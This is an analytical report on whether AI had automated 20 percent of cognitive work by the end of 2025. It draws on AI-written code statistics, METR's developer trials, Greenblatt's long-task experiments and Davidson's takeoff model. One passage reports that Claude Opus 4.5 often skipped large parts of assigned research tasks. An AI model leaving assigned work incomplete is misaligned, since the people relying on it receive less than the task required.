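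Companies often publish figures for AI-written code, but different companies count different things. In the table, Google's figure comes from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Microsoft's and Meta's from TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Anthropic's from PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, and GitHub's from EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a pull request is a proposed change to that code, which other people can review before accepting it.

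| Company | Date | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generates and people review |
| Meta | Late 2025 | 55% (a target) | Code changes in certain groups that an AI agent helps with |
| GitHub | March 2026 | 17% | Pull requests that start with an agent's draft |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into the company's production software |
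| GitHub | September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests that start with an agent's draft |

Suppose a developer adds 200 lines to a program in one change, and AI wrote 150 of them. A company that counts lines would report an AI share of 75 percent. If it counted changes made with AI's help, it would report 100 percent, and if it counted changes made without a person, it would report zero.

Figures from public code are lower than those from the companies. Claude Code wrote about 4 percent of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub in early 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, but that figure excludes all other AI tools. GitHub's 17 percent for March covers agents in general. That share rose quickly after March, so it was probably lower in December 2025. But a count of agents' drafts probably misses the AI-suggested code that developers accept a line or two at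 a time while typing.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much human work AI replaced, because AI changes how much code people produce. In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If AI wrote 80 percent of that, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as they used to (8 × 0.2). If AI wrote 90 percent, people wrote 0.8 times as much. So even with an AI share of 80 percent, engineers could have been writing more code by hand than they did without AI, and most of AI's code would be extra code that nobody used to write. The share is still some evidence of capability, since AI that can write several times the old amount could probably have written much of the old code too.

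### From a share of code to a share of labour

Developers spend much of their week on other things, such as finding out what customers want, reading colleagues' code and going to meetings. A simple formula converts a share of code into a share of the job:

share of job automated = share of time spent writing code × share of code AI writes − share of time spent instructing and checking AI

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30 percent, writing code. If AI takes over 90 percent of the coding, it does 10.8 hours of work, or 27 percent of the job. If the developer then spends 4 hours a week explaining tasks to AI and checking the results, the saving is 6.8 hours, or 17 percent. The saving stays above 20 percent only if explaining and checking take less than 2.8 hours.

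This assumes that every line takes equally long to write. AI may write the routine 90 percent of the code, which used to take only 60 percent of the coding time. It would then do work that used to take 7.2 hours and save 3.2 hours, or 8 percent of the job. On the other hand, the formula leaves out AI's work outside coding, such as finding bugs or writing documentation.

The table gives AI's share of the job before subtracting the time for instructing and checking.

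| Share of code AI writes | If coding takes 30% of the job | If coding takes 50% of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% |
| 80% | 24% | 40% |
| 90% | 27% | 45% |

At Google's figure of 50 percent, AI does a fifth of the job only if coding takes up at least 40 percent of that job. The table's figures are closer to Davidson's measure than the hours saved are, because writing code can count as automated even if a person checks it.

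Even complete automation of software development would not bring AI close to 20 percent of all cognitive work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, with average pay of about $144,000. Together they earned roughly $240 billion, or 2.4 percent of the $10 trillion that American workers earn. If cognitive work accounts for 65 percent of all pay, developers' share of the pay for cognitive work is 3.7 percent. Automating 27 percent of their job would add 1 percentage point to AI's share of cognitive work in the United States, and automating all of it would add less than 4 points. Including testers, data scientists and others who write code might double these figures. The worldwide figures are probably lower, since the United States has an unusually large software industry.

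### METR's trials

The best evidence on how much time AI saved programmers in 2025 comes from two randomized trials by METR. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

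AI could have written much of the code despite the slowdown. Developers can accept a lot of AI's code and still lose more time writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes than they save on coding. In the formula above, instructing and checking would then take more time than AI saves. The trial is also a reason to be careful with any survey in which people estimate their own time savings, including the surveys of the whole workforce.

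METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. This time their tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the second trial didn't clearly show that AI saved time.

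METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people for work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

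At face value, the second trial suggests that ordinary use of AI cut the time spent on programming tasks by 4 to 18 percent in late 2025. Even if developers did only such tasks, AI would have saved them less than 20 percent of their time. The missing tasks could push the true figure above 20 percent, but METR can't say how much they would raise it.

### What developers could hand over

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who had strong reasons to use AI well. On average they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work.

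Full delegation is stricter than Davidson's test, which lets people check AI's work. The survey also predates the strongest models of 2025. Staff surveys can mislead, too. In May 2026, METR reviewed a different survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in a risk report, and thought it gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably.

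METR measures time horizons by testing AI models on tasks, not by asking people's opinions of them. It estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, METR put the 50 percent time horizon at 6 hours and 34 minutes and the 80 percent time horizon at 55 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80 percent figure is more useful to someone deciding how much work to hand over without review.

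Evidence from early 2025 is a poor guide to the end of the year because models were improving so quickly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and later about tenfold a year. At the faster rate, the best models in December 2025 could handle tasks four or five times as long as those the best models could handle in April, when METR's first trial was under way.

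AI can do much longer tasks when it can check its own work. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains how ("SWE" means software engineering). AI first writes tests that the finished program should pass. It then repeatedly runs the program, sees which tests fail and fixes the faults. A mistake at one step seldom ruins the project, because a later test will usually reveal it. This method works especially well for making a replacement for an existing program.

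Greenblatt tried the AI on two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later reminded the AI to keep going and to clean up its code. He judged that it did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the AI's program beat or nearly beat a large piece of commercial software in some respects, but it lacked some features and had various bugs. The code was low quality.

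In March 2026 he estimated that the 50 percent time horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He thinks that is about 20 times as long as the time horizon on METR's tasks, and that the time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third as long as on METR's. For GPT-5.2, these ratios give about 130 hours, or three weeks' work, on the easily checked tasks and 2 to 3 hours on the typical ones.

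Much of this ability was hard to get from an ordinary chatbot or coding tool. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, often skipped large parts of Greenblatt's research tasks until he improved its instructions and wrote software to coordinate several agents. A firm could do the same within the year Davidson allows, so the coding ability of 2025's models was probably greater than their everyday use suggested. But some of Greenblatt's evidence comes from Opus 4.6, which came out after the cutoff.

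### Software development at the end of 2025

AI had probably not yet taken over 20 percent of software development in practice. Google's share of AI-written code implies that AI did 15 to 25 percent of a developer's job there, before subtracting any time developers spent instructing it and checking its work, and Google was probably ahead of most firms. Even in July 2026, few of the software designers in the Epoch AI and Ipsos survey said AI did most of that work.

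AI could probably have easily automated 20 percent of a software developer's job. If coding takes up half the job, AI needs to do two-fifths of the coding to reach 20 percent, and if coding takes up 30 percent, AI needs to do two-thirds. By December 2025 the best models could do much of the well-specified coding, and their ability to write tests and find faults would add to their share. The estimate is less certain for old company software that few people understand, where a developer may spend days working out what a change will break before writing any code.

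### AI research

Much of the work covered by Davidson's separate threshold for AI research is programming, but the rest includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding how to use scarce computing power. Greenblatt thinks only a modest part of this work consists of tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, such as making a well-specified experiment run faster. When he gave AI a hard research problem with a clear measure of success, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It mostly tried small tweaks and was bad at deciding which ideas to pursue.

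AI companies' own figures from 2026 range widely. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, reported OpenAI's claim that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Agents would then account for about 76 percent of all workdays (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but this share would seriously overestimate automation because agents' time can include failed attempts, duplicate runs and work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

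The AI lab Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI therefore made about 12 percent on its own, and the share was probably lower in 2025, when models were weaker. The 12 percent could understate how much of the work AI could do, because a change written entirely by an agent still counts toward the 88 percent if a researcher redirected the agent a few times. It could also overstate AI's share of labour, because the changes AI can make alone are probably quicker and easier than average.

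The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help with building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both could be true, since AI could do a lot of useful work without measurably speeding up the lab's overall progress, especially if researchers mostly wait for computing power. If they conflict, the report's October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of the lab's research, not an interview about its successes.

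METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

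Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

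Davidson's formula for output gives a rough estimate of the automation that such an acceleration implies. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7, which corresponds to automating between 17 and 42 percent of tasks. If the rise started from 1.4 instead, the range is 9 to 24 percent. These ranges are probably too low, since progress depends on computing power as well as labour, and AI was already giving some help before October 2025.

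Those figures describe autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors contributed more than AI did to the acceleration of progress in late 2025, so that acceleration is weak evidence that AI had automated much research by the cutoff.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code allows another estimate. In a July 2026 note, Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. In a Cobb-Douglas model, which economists often use to combine two inputs, research output would then grow by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding and other work must stay in fixed proportions, output can at most double, even if coding takes no time, because researchers still have to do the other half of the work. Some others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. AI may write longer code than people would for the same purpose, and one commenter argued that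 faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones more often. The increase was also measured in the second quarter of 2026, so it gives at most an upper limit for 2025.

A better measure would start from the tasks in AI research instead of lines of code. Epoch AI proposed such an approach in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. Calculating Davidson's share from a list of tasks would require recording how much paid time each task takes and how much of it AI could do well enough without help. The list would also have to stay fixed, like Davidson's 2020 tasks.

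Researchers can also write code three times as fast without learning three times as much, so METR asked about speed and value separately in a 2026 survey on the use of AI. Measurement may still get harder, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure as they improve.

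### Whether other work will follow coding

Some people think coding is ahead simply because AI companies worked hardest on it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the leading AI companies care most about automating their own research, so they have little reason to focus on other jobs except to raise or earn money. For a year or two, AI might therefore remain worse at teaching or writing fiction than it needs to be. Once companies turn to those jobs, automation could arrive more suddenly than it did for programmers.

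Others think coding is a special case. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code for AI to learn from, whereas few firms publish how they settle difficult complaints. Code is also unusually easy to check. Greenblatt points out that companies can train AI on tasks with automatic checks, and that AI can then use similar checks to correct its own work. On tasks without such checks, he finds AI's judgement quite bad in many fields, and improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. He also doubts that good judgement in one field carries over well to others. A more sceptical view is that AI has improved mainly on what researchers can measure, and hardly at all on everything else.

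These explanations partly overlap, since easy checking is one reason that effort on coding produced results so quickly. But they lead to different expectations about other jobs, such as bookkeeping and management. A bookkeeper's accounts have to balance and payments have to match invoices, so AI can check much of that work itself. A manager who reorganises a department may not know for two years whether it was a good idea. If coding is ahead because of effort, AI could learn both jobs once companies make them a priority, but if it is ahead because of easy checking, bookkeeping should follow well before management.

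In 2025, AI was further along in coding than in most other cognitive work, though a few fields, such as translation, may have matched it. Even if AI could readily do 30 percent of software development, it could probably do a smaller share of all cognitive work. Coding's lead would raise the overall estimate for 2025 only to the extent that firms in other fields could have gotten similar results from the models available then, for example by giving them better instructions and automatic checks.

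## Why AI was used less than its test results suggest

At the end of 2025, AI could produce acceptable answers to most office tasks in tests, but it saved American workers only about 2 percent of their hours. People who think AI had passed 20 percent usually explain the gap by saying that firms are slow to change how they work. People who put it in single digits are more likely to think that AI could pass a test but couldn't do the same work inside a real company. The slowness of firms only partly supports the 20 percent view, because Davidson allows them just one year to adapt.

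### The case that firms were slow

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. Many factories that bought an electric motor around 1900 put it where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Computers also spread through offices for years before economists could find much effect on productivity.

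Brynjolfsson and co-authors described the general pattern in 2021 as a productivity J-curve. A firm with a new technology first spends time and money on retraining people and redesigning its processes. Official statistics miss most of what this spending creates, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it climbs. On this account, gains in 2025 should be small however good the AI was, because adoption was still at an early stage.

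*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They say in the introduction that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made an exception for some future break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself.

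Reorganising a whole economy can take decades even if each firm needs only a year. If 5 percent of firms reorganise each year, for example, the change takes 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore supports the 20 percent view only if most of the delay comes before firms start reorganising. The forecast counts against that view if the reorganisation itself takes a determined firm several years.

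Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that large companies adopt products like Claude Code many months later than start-ups do, even though any developer can set it up easily. Before a large company starts using such a product, its lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Somebody has to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and somebody else has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers.

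Most of these delays would fit within Davidson's year. Although Amodei sells the product, he has little reason to exaggerate how long customers take to buy it. But large companies also have more old software that few people understand, which makes the work harder for AI as well, so some of their lag behind start-ups may reflect the limits of what AI could do.

### The case that AI lacked the ability

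Patel had already rejected this kind of explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, in a section headed "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). He argues that firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell a good candidate from a bad one and a bad hire is expensive. AI that worked like a person would be much easier to take on, he says, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could run another copy of a system that had already worked well. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, without waiting for it to reorganise.

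Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. In a June 2025 post, he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours on AI tools for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, all short tasks with text as input and output. He rated the results five out of ten. His larger complaint was that the models didn't improve with feedback the way his human editors had. A model might learn his taste during a session, but it lost most of this when the session ended. By the time of his interview with Amodei, he rated AI's choice of clips at perhaps seven out of ten, and he was still hiring people.

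Training a separate model for each task might get around this. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel accepts this but doubts that it would be profitable, because each lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks that would each need their own training. If he is right, her task fails Davidson's test, which requires automation to be profitable.

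Patel's argument is stronger against AI doing whole jobs than against the 20 percent threshold. He was discussing AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, whereas Davidson counts small subtasks. Patel even wrote that "many tasks will get automated" if AI progress stopped in June 2025, though he thought that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. That is compatible with AI being able to do 15 or 20 percent of cognitive tasks. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who thought that firms could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Five years is too long for Davidson's definition, so even Bricken's view doesn't imply that AI had passed the threshold.

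Patel also pointed to AI revenue, which he said was four orders of magnitude below what AI would earn if it matched knowledge workers. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, based on his own figure of tens of trillions of dollars in wages. Either way, low revenue shows that AI hadn't replaced these workers, but it doesn't explain why.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to the June post that simple extra training would probably solve the podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use feature. If so, a firm large enough to pay for the engineering could readily have automated transcript tidying. For most useful tasks, though, he thought AI was limited by something other than an inability to learn on the job, such as being a poor agent or getting confused. That also counts against the 20 percent view, since the threshold doesn't depend on which ability was missing.

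Amodei also said that models' unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was "actually blocking deployment", although their scores on OSWorld, a test of such skills, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. He disagreed with Patel about learning on the job, at least for programming. He argued that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it at the start of a task. Patel answered that few other jobs have a written memory like a company's code.

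That exchange suggests judging which explanation applies to a job by how much of what the worker needs to know is written down. AI can read a firm's complete manual for coding invoices, but if only a clerk knows the exceptions, somebody has to write them down first. That might take a month in one firm and be hopeless in another.

Patel has since changed his forecast but not this argument. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that by 2030 AI would at least match the best human experts in every field. He reasoned that many results in AI research, like those in mathematics, are easy to check. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that AI was less productive because it lacked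 some learning abilities. He said GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### When one step holds up the rest

Firms can also have good reason not to use AI on a task it does well. Most tasks belong to a sequence, and the steps before and after a task affect whether automating it is worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues model this with chains of steps that AI completes in order, with a person checking only the final result. Adding a step to a chain saves a person's time without requiring another check, but it also adds another chance of failure.

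In their example, a data scientist finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. The numbers here are invented. Each step takes a person an hour, and AI gets any one step right 90 percent of the time. Instructing AI and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and the person has to do both again whenever the result is wrong. Handing work from AI to a person or back, including explaining what has happened so far, takes 15 minutes.

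| Who does the work | Person's time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| A person does all three steps | 180 minutes | – |
| AI does all three and a person checks the report | 41 minutes | 77% |
| AI does all three and a person checks each one | 100 minutes | 44% |
| A person finds the data and AI does the rest as a chain | 112 minutes | 38% |
| AI finds the data, a person analyses it and AI drafts the report | 157 minutes | 13% |

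In each of the last two rows, AI does two of the three steps, so a test that scored the steps separately would give it the same score in both. But AI saves almost three times as much time when its two steps are next to each other. If handing over the work took 27 minutes instead of 15, the arrangement in the last row would save nothing, and a firm would have no reason to use it.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order. Among processes with the same share of steps exposed to AI, AI did less of the work when the exposed steps were scattered. This is a correlation, and the data on what AI does come from Claude logs, so they share the problems of such logs.

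The model offers another explanation for a J-curve. If AI in the example got each step right only half the time, a chain of three would take 240 minutes of checking, longer than doing the work by hand. Checking each step separately would take 180 minutes and save nothing. At 90 percent accuracy per step, AI saves more than three-quarters of the time. A firm could therefore get hardly any benefit from several generations of better models, and then a large benefit from the next. Flat productivity in 2025 could mean that firms were still reorganising, as in Brynjolfsson's version, or that AI wasn't yet reliable enough.

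Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), adds that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another. Firms may therefore wait and adopt a whole package of tools at once. Even a well-run firm would then use AI for less than it can do, although the delay might last no more than a year.

AI can do some of a radiologist's tasks without replacing the radiologist. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that there is a shortage of radiologists. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. In Davidson's count, measuring an organ on a scan can count as automated even if every radiologist keeps their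 job.

Even within a single task, automating only part of the work is often cheapest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the cost of accuracy, which rises steeply as AI gets close to perfect. Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year inspecting parts by eye. A system that does 70 percent of the work for $30,000 a year would save $40,000 after paying for the system. A more accurate system that does 95 percent for $70,000 would save only $25,000. The factory should choose the cheaper system, even though both would save money.

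Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, such as inspecting products. They found that single firms could worthwhilely automate visual work that accounts for only about 11 percent of the wages paid for it, mostly by automating parts of tasks. The share rises sharply if one supplier builds a system for the whole economy and spreads the cost. It should also be larger for language models, so the 11 percent isn't an estimate for all cognitive work. But it shows that AI can be capable of a lot of work that isn't worth automating, which Davidson's definition excludes.

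Fixed costs also make the answer depend on firm size. Neil Thompson, one of Li's co-authors, says in Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026) that fixed costs favour larger firms. A bank with 2,000 people on the same task can recover the cost of connecting AI to its records far more easily than an office with two. But the small office's work could still count towards the 20 percent if a software company could profitably build the connection once and sell it to thousands of such offices within the year.

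### What firms achieved within the year

By early December 2026, the year that Davidson allows firms was almost over. If AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the end of 2025, firms that tried hard should already have handed a good deal of work to the models available then.

Clean tests of what 2025 models could do at work are rare because the firms that try hardest to use AI are also the first to switch to newer models. A newer model's success at a job doesn't show that a 2025 model could have done it. Its failure is more informative, because a weaker 2025 model almost certainly couldn't have done the job either.

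AI companies are a good place to look for automation because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models made Anthropic 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. By Davidson's formula for output, that corresponds to automating 5 to 17 percent of the company's tasks. As with METR's figures, the true share may be higher. This is a good result for models that were mostly from 2025, with ten months of 2026 still to go. But Anthropic is a software company, where AI should do unusually well.

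Anthropic has also published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Patel's essay on AI development, this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to over 26 percent in August. The February figure suggests that the models of 2025 could lead almost none of this work, even at the company that made them. AI may still have been doing far more than 1 percent of the work, because leading is much harder than doing small tasks under direction. Anthropic had newer models by August, and better models are a more likely explanation for such a steep rise than slow reorganisation at the company.

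Several failures of 2026 models also count as evidence against the models of 2025. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could not complete any of Epoch AI's 11 assignments to its standard, and most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person in October. Patel, who is keen to use AI, still employs editors for his podcast. Bureaucracy can't explain this, because his firm is small and has no procurement department. These cases mostly concern whole assignments or unsupervised work, so they are weaker evidence about the small tasks that Davidson counts.

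An experiment with start-ups by Kim and co-authors (2026), which Demirer and colleagues cite, is better evidence for the slow-adoption view. All the start-ups had the same AI tools and training, but some founders learned more than others about how to reorganise production around AI. Demirer and colleagues take the results as evidence that new technology raises productivity mainly when firms also change how they work. Since the tools were the same, a lack of ability in the AI can't explain the difference between the start-ups. The experiment doesn't show how close a reorganised firm would get to 20 percent automation.

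So far, lack of ability seems to better explain why people didn't use AI more for whole assignments, while slow adoption seems to better explain why they didn't use it more for many small text tasks. In 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, still counted the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting.

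A firm could separate the two explanations by changing the model and the way of working one at a time. Suppose an insurer's claims department saved 3 percent of its labour in 2025, then spent a year rebuilding its work around AI, switched to a 2026 model, and now saves 45 percent. It could run the rebuilt process with the old model for a month. If the saving stayed at 40 percent, the old model had been good enough and the department had been slow to change how it worked. If the saving fell to 6 percent, nearly all of the gain came from the new model.

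The saving in such a department would have to be well above 20 percent to support the 20 percent view, because AI could do little of the cognitive work that isn't text-based. If text-based tasks account for half of the pay for cognitive work, AI has to be able to take over about 40 percent of them to reach 20 percent overall. Savings near 40 percent with 2025 models, across many kinds of office and not only in software, would support the view that firms were slow to use AI, while savings below 10 percent at firms that had spent the whole year trying would support the view that the AI wasn't capable enough.

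## What an early or late date for 20 percent implies for full automation

If AI crossed the 20 percent threshold by the end of 2025, takeoff in Davidson's sense had been under way for almost a year by early December 2026. If AI hadn't crossed it, takeoff had not yet begun. In Davidson's model, a one-year delay in crossing the threshold often does not delay full automation by exactly one year.

### Adding the takeoff duration to the crossing date

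Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain settings. Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth had a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, half shorter than 2.9 years, and a tenth longer than 12.5 years. The table adds these durations to two possible dates for reaching 20 percent automation.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
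|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff duration | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Full automation if AI crossed at the end of 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Mid-2038 |
| Full automation if AI crosses at the end of 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 | Mid-2041 |

Davidson's personal forecast has the same median as the simulations but a wider spread, because the simulations leave out sudden jumps in ability and the ordinary delays of building and deploying AI. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.3, 3 and 20 years. Counted from the end of 2025, these put full automation in spring 2026, at the end of 2028 and at the end of 2045.

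Some of these dates have already passed. In Epoch AI's latest trial, even the newest models fell short of its standard on every assignment, so AI could not do all cognitive work by December 2026. If AI reached 20 percent automation at the end of 2025, that rules out takeoffs shorter than about 11 months, which make up roughly 13 percent of the simulations. The remaining simulations have a median takeoff of between three and a half and four years, which moves the median date for full automation from late 2028 to the second half of 2029.

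If AI had crossed 20 percent only in AI research, full automation of that research would come in spring 2030, based on a median time of 4.3 years to go from 20 to 100 percent of the tasks in software and hardware research. This takeoff is longer because it usually starts earlier, when AI can still do little of the work in the wider economy.

### Why the duration depends on the crossing date

In the model, the takeoff duration depends on how wide the effective FLOP gap is and how quickly effective compute grows. Adding a fixed number of years to the date of 20 percent automation to get the date of full automation ignores this.

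In Davidson's simplest calculation, the gap is four orders of magnitude and growth is about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. Modelling investment more carefully raised this to 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth cut it to five, and drawing the model's inputs at random cut the median to about three. Takeoff length therefore depends heavily on how much AI accelerates its own development, which people still dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, while METR attributed 80 percent.

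The most important setting is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything. Davidson's median was about 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He repeated the simulations with a median of about 10^31 for people who thought his figure was too high.

| | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff duration, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
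| Takeoff duration, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff duration, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |

Davidson gives two reasons why takeoff is faster when full automation requires less training compute. First, the compute gap between 20 percent and full automation can't be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to full automation, so a low requirement limits the gap. Second, developers would start to cross the gap while their largest runs still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by moving chips to one big run, without waiting for factories to make more.

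An early crossing suggests that the requirement may be low, so the 1.7 years may be the better figure to add. That would move the middle date for full automation from late 2028 to autumn 2027.

A more basic problem with borrowing either figure is that the Full Takeoff Model, with its default settings, has AI reaching even 1 percent automation only around 2029. In the main simulations, subtracting the median duration from the median date of full automation puts a typical 20 percent crossing around 2040. (The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly different version, with a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.) Anyone who adds 2.9 years to the end of 2025 is taking a duration from simulations that mostly cross about 15 years later, with different chips, budgets and algorithms. If AI did reach 20 percent in 2025, some of the model's settings were badly wrong,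 and the duration has to be recalculated with corrected ones.

### How much effective compute the models of 2025 had

Davidson's best guess was that AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. The 10^32 figure can be compared with the training runs of 2025.

The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Other leading models used less. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and it found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. So 10^26 is a reasonable round figure for the models that did best in 2025. Grok 4 is a poor guide to what a given amount of training could achieve, because it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' improvements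 in algorithms.

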